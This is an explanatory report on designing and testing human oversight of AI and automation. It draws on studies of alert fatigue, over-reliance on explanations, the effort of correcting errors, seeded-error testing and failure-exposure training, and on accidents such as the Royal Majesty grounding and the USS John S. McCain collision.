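Overriding an alert can be correct, because many warnings do not apply to the patient. In *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2018) found that clinicians overrode 73% of alerts. The researchers judged about 60% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. On these figures, 100 alerts would lead to 44 appropriate overrides, 29 inappropriate ones and 27 acceptances. The largest group is therefore alerts that interrupted clinicians unnecessarily. Even if all 27 accepted alerts were useful, clinicians dismissed about half of the alerts that deserved attention. In intensive care, Wong and colleagues (2018) found that inappropriate overrides were about six times as likely as appropriate ones to be associated with actual or potential harm from a drug.

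In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) used records from 112 primary-care clinicians to test whether doctors become numb to alerts over time, along with other explanations for alert fatigue. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit, and it also fell as more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But clinicians did not become less responsive to a newly introduced alert as the months passed. This suggests that uninformative repetition reduces acceptance more than exposure over time does, which is encouraging because software can suppress repeats.

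Ranking alerts by severity also seems to help. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals whose software drew on the same information about drug interactions. Clinicians accepted 29% of moderately severe warnings at the hospital where the display varied with severity, compared with 10% at the hospital where all warnings looked alike. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, so it is uncertain how much of the gap was due to the display. The same reasoning applies to approval prompts from AI agents (systems that take actions to complete multi-step tasks), which can also become too frequent for users to read carefully.

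Reducing the number of alarms also carries a risk. The crew of the Royal Majesty normally set the ship's depth alarm to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel. In port they set it to zero so that it wouldn't sound continuously. After the grounding, investigators found it set to zero. At the usual setting, it might have alerted the officer on watch as much as 40 minutes before the ship struck. Overseers may need to switch off a nuisance alarm, but they also need a clear indication that it is off, or a setting that turns it back on automatically.

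### Controls and displays that people misread

On 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker it was overtaking in the Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*. The crew believed they had lost steering, although it worked throughout.

The trouble began when the crew moved control of the engines from the helm, where a sailor was also steering, to a second station called the lee helm. Someone unintentionally moved the steering as well. The helmsman could not control the rudder and reported a loss of steering, and the captain ordered the ship to slow down. According to *USS McCain Collision* in The Maritime Executive, the sailor at the lee helm pulled back the throttle for the port propeller. The two throttles were not linked, so the starboard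 propeller kept turning at the rate for 20 knots and the ship began to swing to port, towards the tanker.

The crew had mistaken a transfer of steering for a breakdown, and had not realised that an order meant for both propellers had reached only one. The design made both mistakes easier to make. In a passage quoted by Task & Purpose, a military news site, the NTSB called the separate transfer of each propeller's thrust "unnecessarily complex". It also noted that the sailor using the touch screen could not feel when the throttles were unlinked and mismatched. A sailor can easily see and feel that two physical levers are at different positions, but has to read the difference on a touch screen. The steering system was also running in a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against accidental transfer, the NTSB said when it announced its findings.

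The ship's control console had an emergency override button. According to the NTSB's findings, reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker, pressing it would have restored control of the steering and probably avoided the collision, but nobody pressed it. Training had not ensured that the crew could transfer steering and thrust between stations, and the written procedures did not describe how to do it. Several of the sailors on watch had come from another warship with "significantly different" steering controls, according to an investigation report quoted in Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*. Some were also acutely fatigued.

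The NTSB gave the probable cause of the collision as a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It also found that the screen design made the operators' errors more likely. Describing the collision as a touch-screen accident is therefore too simple. Either better training or better controls might have allowed the tired crew to complete the manoeuvre safely. In 2019 the Navy planned to install physical throttles on all destroyers of the class that had the touch-screen system, starting in summer 2020, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019).

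A display can also mislead users by making information look more certain than it is. The Royal Majesty's map showed the ship on its track, in the same detail whether the position came from satellites or from an estimate. Lookouts reported red lights that ships in the correct lane would not normally see, and later blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did not act on them. The NTSB concluded that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display". It blamed the second officer's failure to act as well as the equipment. This was reasonable, because he had also told the master that he had seen a buoy when he had not.

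### When explanations help

Designers often try to prevent misreading by having an AI system explain its output, hoping that an overseer who can see the reasons will notice when they are bad. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested this by having people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer logic questions with help from an AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. An answer is more persuasive when it comes with an argument, and wrong answers can come with plausible arguments.

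In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. Across five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. The researchers reasoned that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as solving the maze, people may as well accept the answer or do the work themselves. A route drawn through a difficult maze is much easier to check, because people can follow it by eye and see whether it crosses a wall.

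The two sets of results are consistent if an explanation's usefulness depends on whether it lets the overseer test the answer. A summary that links each claim to a passage in the original document lets the reader look for mismatches. A coloured patch over a suspected bleed shows the radiologist where to look, but they still have to decide whether it is blood or a harmless calcification. A paragraph of fluent reasoning about the patch may only make the answer more persuasive, without making it easier to test. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe explanations that change with the AI's confidence, for example by presenting alternative answers when confidence is low. This could discourage an overseer from settling on the first answer, if the confidence estimate is sound.

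### When correcting an error takes too much effort

An overseer who spots an error still has to act on it, and many interfaces make it easier to accept the AI's output than to reject it. Accepting takes one click, while rejecting opens a form. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of that difference on 2,784 online crowd workers.

Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure for a particular year and category, "according to the AI", which the worker had to mark as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared these suggestions by hand to control the errors. They randomly assigned some workers to also enter the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as incorrect.

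Workers who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for workers without the extra step, and there was no difference after a statistical model adjusted for the workers' characteristics. Beck and colleagues emphasise the errors that workers accepted, but the extra effort seems to have made workers more reluctant to object without making them worse at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones.

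That reluctance matters most where a missed error does far more harm than a needless correction. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would be similarly reluctant to reject an AI's recommendation if doing so required extra documentation. If they were, an organisation that required a written reason for every override, but none for agreement, would discourage the interventions it had appointed people to make.

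The kind of error made a much larger difference than the extra step. Workers caught 82% of suggestions with misspelt numbers and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors they could recognise only by applying the accounting rules, although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect, perhaps because it was small (£0.75) or because the task was too hard.

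Workers who had expressed doubts about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. The Greek teachers' poor opinion of AI grading, by contrast, gave them little protection. However, the workers' test favoured sceptics, because four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score were wrong. If only 2% had been wrong, the sceptics' needless rejections would have counted for much more.

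Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the suggestions and another correct those that the first group rejects. Making errors easier to correct would also help. In *OmniScribble* (2026), eight people animated sketches with an AI tool that let them accept a proposal, repair it by hand or ask for a new one. They accepted most proposals immediately, but five of the eight stepped in at least once. They preferred to fix small flaws by moving a few strokes themselves, because this was quicker than waiting for a new proposal, which might spoil parts that were already good. The study was small and little was at stake, but it is plausible that radiologists would also be more likely to correct an AI's draft report if they could change one sentence than if they had to discard the draft and start again.

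### Making people think before they accept

Interfaces can also make it harder to accept AI advice without thinking. In medicine, "cognitive forcing" has long referred to techniques that interrupt a doctor's quick judgement, such as a checklist or a pause to rule out another diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants chose replacements for high-carbohydrate ingredients in pictures of meals, with suggestions from a simulated AI. In one version, participants decided before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in a third they saw it only if they asked.

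These forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was also greater for people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, so forcing may be least helpful to the people who need it most. Under ISO's definition of usability, a forcing design can be more effective but less satisfying. A company that chooses its interface by customer ratings alone would probably remove it.

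Later work casts doubt on how much deciding first improves judgement. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They seem to have defended the answers they had already committed to. The annotation experiment showed the same pattern in the other direction. Here, deciding first made people readier to reject the AI's output but no better at choosing which output to reject.

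Deciding first is still clearly useful where the overseer has information that the AI lacks, because it puts that information on record before the AI's answer can influence it. It is harder to justify when the AI diagnoses more accurately, as DocBot did, because the overseer may defend a worse first answer. The delay also adds up over hundreds of cases a day, so designers might require overseers to decide first only where an error would be serious or the AI is known to be weak.

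### When the warning itself is wrong

A signal that marks doubtful outputs would let overseers focus on checking those. The 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such a signal with 72 physicians who had received AI training. They assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. A control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. This rating averaged the ratings of three language models from different families.

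Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), as graded by reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in. The benefit is probably real, but could be slight or substantial. The trial tested both signals together, so it cannot separate their effects. The case-by-case rating seems the more likely cause, since a benchmark score describes average performance and cannot identify which of six recommendations is wrong. The overall score also does not show whether physicians rejected more bad advice, made better use of good advice, or both.

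Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, which makes a warning signal look more dependable than it would be in practice. Suppose a red light appears for 90% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. If half of 1,000 outputs are wrong, 450 of the 500 red lights will be justified. If only 20 outputs are wrong, just 18 of the 116 red lights will be justified. The signal distinguishes wrong outputs from correct ones as well as before, but about five out of six warnings are now false, which gives an overseer good reason to start ignoring them.

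False alarms and missed errors affect people differently. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) compared them by having people monitor a system with an imperfect alarm. When the alarm missed faults, people relied less on its silence and checked for themselves. When it often sounded without cause, they responded less to its warnings and also trusted its silence less. False alarms harmed overall performance more than misses did. These were laboratory tasks in which people could learn how the alarm behaved, and an overseer whose alarm fails once a year cannot learn this way.

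The autopilot on the Royal Majesty sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from its own dead-reckoning estimate. This alarm had usually gone off during earlier interruptions to the GPS signal, so the officers came to depend on it instead of checking the receiver for the small letters that showed the signal was lost. On the voyage when the ship ran aground, the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed readings as the autopilot. The two positions therefore agreed almost exactly while both drifted away from the ship's true position, and the alarm did not sound. The NTSB called this a "primary/backup inversion", in which people rely on a backup warning and stop watching the primary indicator.

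A language model that gives a green light to another model's output could be making the same mistake as the model it checks. Using three models from different families, as in the physicians' trial, should reduce this risk, but models trained on similar material may still share a mistake. The signal reassures the overseer most when all the models agree, even if their answer is wrong. Designers can lower the risk by basing the signal on something the AI did not use, such as a laboratory result or a second measurement, and by showing the overseer what the signal is based on. Overseers can also check a random sample of the outputs marked green, because otherwise nobody will find out how often the green light is wrong.

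## Designing and testing oversight with the people who do it

An interface that helps overseers in an experiment may not help them in a particular hospital, where the staff, scanners and workload are different. Developers find out whether it does by studying the overseers and testing the oversight arrangement with them. ISO's standard on human-centred design divides this work into four activities: understanding the context of use, specifying user requirements, producing designs and evaluating them. Teams repeat these activities as often as the results require. ISO also counts monitoring after release as part of evaluation, so the work continues for as long as people use the system.

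### From first study to withdrawal

The head-CT tool described by Gaube and colleagues can show what this involves. The weaknesses mentioned here come from their worked example, but the design team is imaginary.

The team first studies the *context of use* by watching radiologists read scans, including at night and when colleagues interrupt them. It learns that the hospital sends some out-of-hours scans to an outside company, which uses a different AI tool. Radiologists who work for both need training in how the two tools differ. The team also finds that some scans never reach the AI server, and that these look the same on the worklist as scans in which the tool found nothing. The software can detect which scans it has not processed, so having it label them "not analysed" is a better remedy than teaching radiologists to keep the problem in mind.

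Some problems appear only when people use a system at work. CIEHF's *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a 2021 white paper from Britain's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, describes a Google Health system for detecting diabetic eye disease. The system had matched specialists in a study of past cases, but in Thai clinics the lighting varied, and it rejected many photographs that human readers could have assessed. Staff retook pictures and patients waited longer. Slow internet connections also caused backlogs, and better training in the software would not have fixed the connections or the lighting.

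*Requirements* turn such observations into statements that someone can test. For example, one might say that radiologists on a night shift must catch at least 80% of the bleeds the tool misses, while wrongly overriding no more than 1% of its correct outputs. "The display must be clear" is too vague to test. The team also has to decide who will deal with each known weakness. As a rule, designers should remove problems that the software can detect or prevent, and trainers should prepare people for judgements that depend on the image and the patient. The tool does worse on poorly acquired images, but software can often recognise these, so the tool could withhold its score for them. It also does worse when a bleed looks unusual, which software is less likely to notice, so radiologists need practice with such cases.

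When *producing designs*, the team gives radiologists sketches or simple working screens and asks them to go through past cases. If several radiologists misread the same symbol, the designers should change it. If the radiologists read the screen correctly but cannot say when the tool is likely to be wrong, they need to learn more about the tool. Watching people use prototypes therefore helps the team distinguish a bad display from a gap in knowledge before anyone writes a training course.

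Evaluation before release should use the hospital's own scans and staff, because the vendor's performance figures may not hold there. CIEHF cites a widely used sepsis prediction model that was much less accurate in an independent study than in its internal validation, and produced many false alerts. Staff training cannot make up for a tool that performs badly on local patients. If the tool performs well, training should cover the errors that radiologists still miss with the finished interface.

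After release, the senior radiologists' regular reviews can show how to fix a problem. If overrides cluster on scans from one machine, the tool probably does not suit that machine, and the hospital should restrict or recalibrate the tool for those scans. If one radiologist keeps overriding outputs that colleagues accept, that person may need training, or may have noticed something the others missed.

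A *model update* can make an overseer's experience misleading. Suppose a new version is more accurate on blurred scans but misses more small bleeds near the skull. Radiologists who learned from the old version will keep checking blurred scans closely and may pay too little attention to the area near the skull. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues found in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that an update could make an AI more accurate and still lower the performance of the people using it, if it introduced errors where they had learned to trust it. Vendors can look for updates that avoid such errors, and hospitals can tell radiologists what has changed and test them again. According to Gaube and colleagues, system changes in air traffic control often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use them.

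*Withdrawal* also needs planning. If the hospital suspends the tool, radiologists lose the flags and sorted worklist they are used to. The screen should clearly show that the list is back in order of arrival, because a radiologist who thinks it is still sorted by urgency could leave a bleed waiting. The hospital also has to give radiologists practice in working without the tool before it is withdrawn.

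### Experts who graded instead of overseeing

Involving overseers early can reveal that they understand the job differently from the people who designed it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops with twelve people who had experience of grading in psychology or computer science. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 printed exam answers with points awarded by an AI, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told participants that university rules required a human overseer, and asked them to think about how they would approach the task in future.

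Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their result with the AI's. They later judged this inefficient, and many felt frustrated, bored or useless. One psychologist knew the job was to oversee the AI, but the layout of the answers brought back old grading habits.

On reflection, participants preferred to check a selection. Some would check answers with full marks, no marks or unusual content, because they expected the AI to do worse on these. Others would check students who had only just failed, or the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. Each choice can miss errors. Checking narrow failures protects students from harsh marking but lets overgenerous marks stand, and the participants had no evidence that the AI did worse on extreme cases. One participant who looked for overgenerous marks felt bad about taking points away, while another who tried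 to save students from failing unfairly had a better experience. Overseers who choose their own cases may therefore come to favour errors that are pleasant to correct. An organisation could guard against this by adding some randomly chosen cases.

In a second session, the groups designed interfaces on paper. Two groups removed the accept-or-reject decision for individual answers and kept only a button to finish the task, so that users would not feel obliged to grade everything. One of these groups also separated finding errors from fixing them, which makes the overseer's role clearer but could make errors harder to correct.

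Faas and colleagues combined these results with an existing theory of job design and arrived at five characteristics of good oversight work:

- **Stimulating:** the work uses varied skills and makes a meaningful contribution.
- **Mastery:** overseers understand the AI and their own role, and get feedback on how they are doing.
- **Autonomous:** they have some choice over when and how they check.
- **Relational:** they have contact with colleagues and can see how their work affects other people.
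- **Tolerable:** the workload is manageable and their duties do not conflict.

Under these headings they list twelve points for designers to consider, and they warn that the points can conflict. For example, showing overseers how many outputs they haven't checked gives them feedback but may make them want to check everything again. Some participants wanted the AI to behave like a colleague, and one group drew a penguin that danced when a student gave a good answer. Such a character might make the work less lonely, but it could also make people trust the AI too much.

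The workshops are good evidence that experienced people can slip back into doing their old job when asked to oversee a machine. The evidence for the remedies is weaker, because nobody tested the paper designs or measured how many of the AI's errors the participants caught.

### Three months with a learning assistant

The 2026 field study by Faas and colleagues tested some of these ideas in real work. Each of the eight tutors had to give weekly feedback on at least five conversations between students and the AI learning assistant. The assistant had 2,493 interactions with the 159 students over the term, so the tutors left most of them unread. After six weeks the tutors discussed the work in a workshop, and from week nine they used an interface with six changes.

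| Change | What it did | How tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors select conversations, for example by length | Valued the control and found the work more stimulating |
| Peer sharing | Let them show a conversation to other tutors with a comment | Felt a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave them comments on their own feedback | Found it useful but wanted it more often |
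| Save for later | Kept a conversation for another time | Said little about it, though one kept cases to discuss with others |
| Student messaging | Sent a message to an anonymous student, who could not reply | Could step in more directly but felt little connection |
| Change to the assistant | Revised its instructions using the tutors' earlier feedback | Saw more purpose in the work but wanted regular changes |

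The filter and peer sharing helped most. In questionnaires, seven of the eight tutors also reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes. But they had used the new interface for only about three weeks, and there was no comparison group.

The tutors still doubted that their interventions mattered, with good reason. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before letting it affect students, so the research team used it to change the assistant only once, when the new interface was introduced. The revised instructions told the assistant to keep its explanations short and give less away in its hints. One tutor noticed the change, but the tutors did not see their later feedback improve the assistant further. A better interface could not solve this problem, because the tutors' feedback had no effect on the assistant for most of the term.

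The tutors were also unsure what counted as good behaviour by the assistant. Too little help leaves students stuck and too much does the exercise for them, but nobody had set the right balance. One tutor said that giving feedback felt "like giving an opinion", and the group noticed that their judgements conflicted. Faas and colleagues argue that the teaching team or another responsible body has to choose the standard, because an interface can only display one that has already been chosen. Without a standard, trainers have no agreed errors to teach and researchers cannot calculate a hit rate.

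Some tutors valued the work because they learned from the assistant's answers. But Faas and colleagues point out that an overseer who learns from the system how to judge answers becomes less able to judge the system independently.

### Writing down who does what

Organisations would find some of these gaps earlier if they had to describe the arrangement in writing. Gaube and colleagues' template has three parts. The first describes the task, the AI system and its known weaknesses, the people who use it and the organisation around them. The second describes the oversight, including its goals, tools, staff and reporting lines. The third sets out how overseers carry out each of the four steps, from monitoring to intervening. Users of the template fill in the last two parts separately for live oversight, longer-term review of the system and compliance, leaving out whatever does not apply.

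The researchers tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, an AI system transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant's fit for the job from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower applicants' scores. A hiring manager checks whether the system is suitable for each applicant, using a tool that warns of poor sound and transcription errors. A technician watches for problems across groups of applicants, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems amount to unfairness.

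Documenting the roles and decision thresholds revealed a risk that responsibility would be spread across two designated overseers. Gaube and colleagues do not say which two, but the completed form suggests how this could happen. It leaves all overseers to decide when to intervene, and gives no error rate at which one of them must act. The manager could assume that the technician would stop a faulty system, while the technician waited for the manager to report a problem. Setting a fixed threshold and naming the person who must act would address this better than a course on responsibility. The form also gives managers the job of looking out for accents that might affect the score. Designers could take over part of that job by having the system withhold the score whenever the transcript is unreliable.

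The template therefore seems useful for finding gaps on paper. Gaube and colleagues recommend that people who know the work, the technology and the rules fill it in together. They have not shown that organisations using it catch more errors.

### What satisfaction scores leave out

Asking overseers what they think of an arrangement is a simple way to evaluate it. Faas and colleagues used the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire with ten statements such as "I thought the system was easy to use" and "I felt very confident using the system". None of the statements is about whether the user noticed a wrong output. The tutors' ratings tended to improve after the interface changed, but their doubts about the effect of their work remained.

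*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. It concludes that ratings of trust or confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately, since people may trust it simply because it agrees with them. Measuring how often people agree with the AI does not show this either unless the researchers know when the AI was right.

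Low scores are still worth investigating because overseers who dislike a system may find ways around it. Some of the tutors did this by sharing conversations through private channels before the interface let them. A high score shows that people are willing to use the system, but testers have to find out separately whether those people catch its errors.

### Testing with seeded errors

Testers need to know where the errors are to measure how many overseers catch. They can place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real or realistic outputs. For the head-CT tool, they could take old scans with confirmed diagnoses and remove the flag from some that show a bleed, or add a flag to some that don't. Using old scans also keeps the test from delaying anyone's treatment.

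Testers should recruit the people who will do the job, including less experienced staff and those who work nights. However, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used people without relevant expertise, and seven only simulated the AI. Testers should also reproduce the usual caseload, interruptions and other tasks, because competing tasks make people miss more failures.

The seeded errors should resemble the system's real ones and go in both directions. Since some kinds are much harder to spot than others, testers should report a hit rate for each kind. A test can include only errors that somebody has thought of, so the hospital also needs to check a random sample of ordinary cases for unexpected errors.

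How often the errors appear also matters. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A test in which half the outputs are wrong will therefore probably overstate how well overseers catch errors at work. Airports avoid this problem by periodically inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags during normal shifts and telling the screener afterwards.

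Testing oversight at realistic error rates requires many cases. If radiologists catch 7 of 10 seeded errors, their true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 78%. Estimating the false-alarm rate takes even more cases. With a hit rate of 70% and a tool that errs in 2% of cases, review reduces the number of errors only if radiologists wrongly override fewer than about 1.4% of correct outputs. If they override none of 100 correct outputs, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. They would have to review about 210 correct outputs without overriding any before testers could be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1.4%. These figures assume that every reading is independent, so testers also need several radiologists to find out how much individuals differ.

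Testers should measure the time to intervene from when evidence of the error becomes available until the action takes effect. If the tool fails to flag a bleed, this includes the scan's wait in the queue. An average can hide a few dangerous delays, so testers should also report how many interventions came too late to help.

### Comparing the person, the AI and the two together

A test also needs a baseline. Suppose radiologists first record whether they see a bleed on each of 200 scans, then see the tool's answer and give their final answer. The results might be as follows.

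| Radiologist's first answer | Tool's answer | Scans | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 130 | 130 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

The radiologists are right on 150 scans when they work alone and on 169 when they use the tool, but the tool alone is right on 170. When the radiologists use it, they correct 15 of its errors and add 16 of their own.

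Two measures that Raees and Papangelis describe help to explain this. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which people change a wrong answer after the AI gives them the right one, which the radiologists did in 24 of 40 cases (60%). *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which people keep a right answer when the AI gives a wrong one, which they did in 15 of 20 (75%). The radiologists resist bad advice fairly well and lose more by rejecting good advice, so warning them to be more sceptical would probably make their results worse. Their hit rate is only 50% because it also counts the 10 scans that both they and the tool got wrong, which need a better source of information.

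Both measures require people to answer before they see the AI's output, and answering first can make them more likely to stick to their own view. If the hospital's software will show the tool's answer straight away, testers should do the same in the main test and measure unaided performance separately.

Many studies have found the pattern in this example. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was small (0.23 standard deviations) and appeared mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to outperform both. The experiments tested AI systems that are now old, and mostly gave people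 advice on individual decisions, so the average is a poor guide to what carefully designed oversight could achieve.

Later evidence is mixed. In the GPT-4 trial, physicians with access to the model again did worse than the model alone. The MASAI trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so its good results cannot show how much the radiologists added. Raees and Papangelis report that appropriate reliance improved in some experiments when people had to think before accepting advice and when they were given a second opinion, while displaying the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect.

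The most important comparison depends on the decision. A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool should compare radiologists' performance with and without it. A hospital that already has the tool and wants to know whether review prevents harm should compare reviewed outputs with the tool's unreviewed outputs, counting a missed bleed as worse than an unnecessary second scan.

The results may also show that people should review only some of the cases. In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and to send uncertain cases to people along with its prediction. Most of the benefit came from dividing the cases this way, and showing people the predictions added very little. In a hospital, such a policy would be safe only if the tool's confidence were reliable for local patients, which the hospital could check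 by running the tool on its old scans.

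## What practice with automation failures teaches operators

When a test shows that overseers still miss errors despite a well-designed interface, the usual next step is training. Training can tell people that a system fails, give them a sense of when and how it fails, and help them practise checking until it becomes a habit. One sentence in an introductory talk can tell people that failures happen, but experiments from Berlin suggest that experiencing a failure changes their behaviour much more. Training in which people experience actual failures is called failure-exposure training.

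### A warning compared with experience

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) asked 24 engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. The system normally kept oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions within range by itself, but valves could leak or block and sensors could fail. When an automated aid detected a fault, it raised an alarm, named the cause and listed the steps for dealing with the fault, which the student then carried out.

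Students could check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading appeared only when they clicked it and vanished after ten seconds, so the computer's log recorded what they looked up. They also had to write down a reading every minute and click a symbol that appeared at unpredictable times, so monitoring competed with other work.

The students spent four hours on one day learning to find and repair faults without the aid, and learned to use it on another day. The experimenters told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then handled all ten practice faults correctly for half the students, but raised no alarm for two of the ten when the other half practised. The second group recorded the faults they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback on this record after each 20-minute unit, so they found out about any fault they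 had overlooked.

The test followed in the same session and lasted 100 minutes, with 14 faults. The aid raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth, but was otherwise correct. A student was counted as failing to notice a missed alarm if a cabin reading went beyond its outer limit before they responded. One student did not follow the instructions, so the results cover 23 students.

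| Measure | Warned only | Warned and trained with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings looked up per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Failed to notice the second missed alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

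All the students had heard the warning that same day, but most of those who received only the warning failed to notice the first missed alarm. Students who had also experienced missed alarms during practice looked up about a third more readings while the aid was silent, and most of them noticed the fault.

By the second missed alarm, only three faults later, the warned-only students had experienced a failure themselves and were doing almost as well as those who had met failures in training. Operators can therefore learn much the same lesson from a failure at work as from one in training, but they may miss a real fault in the process. This is a strong argument for failure-exposure training in systems that rarely fail, because the first failure an operator meets may be the one that causes harm.

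### Each kind of failure needs its own practice

Practice with missed alarms did not help students catch a wrong diagnosis. About three-quarters of the students ordered the wrong repair that the aid suggested for the last fault, and they were split almost evenly between the group that had practised with missed alarms and the group that had not. Both groups had seen only correct diagnoses in training.

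An earlier companion experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), which Bahner and colleagues summarise, did the reverse. Half the participants saw wrong diagnoses in training, while the others were only told that failures might occur. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at the readings any more often when the aid reported no fault. The researchers found this lack of transfer only when exploring their data afterwards, so the 2008 experiment is better evidence because Bahner and colleagues had predicted its result.

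Operators can catch a missed alarm only if they keep checking the readings when nothing on the screen prompts them to, whereas catching a wrong diagnosis requires looking up the readings that would contradict it before ordering the repair. Practising one therefore gives little practice in the other. Students who failed to catch missed alarms were no more likely than others to follow the wrong diagnosis, although a group of 23 is too small to rule out a weak connection.

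Muir and Moray found more transfer in 1996, reporting that distrust of one function of a system spread to its other functions. Bahner and colleagues think it is better if distrust does not spread, because an operator who judges each function on its own record can rely on the good ones and check the poor ones. On this view, the students learned correctly from what they saw, and the training was at fault for covering only one kind of failure. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every automated function.

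For the head-CT tool, a full set of failures would include bleeds it fails to flag, harmless calcifications it marks as blood, urgent scans it puts too low on the worklist and errors in its draft reports. If the Berlin results carry over to such tools, a course built only from missed bleeds would make radiologists read unflagged scans more carefully but no less likely to accept a false mark. It is less clear how finely trainers need to divide the failures, for example whether practice with one kind of missed bleed helps with another.

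The experiments also provide little evidence about teaching people *when* a system is likely to fail. Nothing warned the students that the aid was about to miss a fault or get a diagnosis wrong, so they could catch its errors only by checking every time. Many AI tools are known to perform worse on certain inputs, such as blurred scans, and trainers can teach radiologists to look harder in those cases. That should take less effort than checking everything equally, but it needs to be tested separately.

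### One early failure

In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested whether people who have seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis are less likely to follow a later one, as well as more likely to check. They used a newer version of the simulation, in which the aid carried out the repair itself once the participant confirmed its diagnosis. The 88 engineering students first practised without the aid, and only those who passed a 45-minute test on a second day went on to the experiment. The experimenters again told everyone that the aid could fail and to always cross-check it.

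Half the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the main session. Every student then received either five or twenty correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure (20.4%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%).

This improvement seems to have required little effort. Over the longer sessions, students who experienced an early automation failure looked up 97.4% of the readings needed to check a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others, and did not take significantly longer to decide.

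Students' ratings of their trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking stayed high throughout the recovery. An organisation that surveyed its overseers' trust in a system would therefore learn little about whether they were still checking it.

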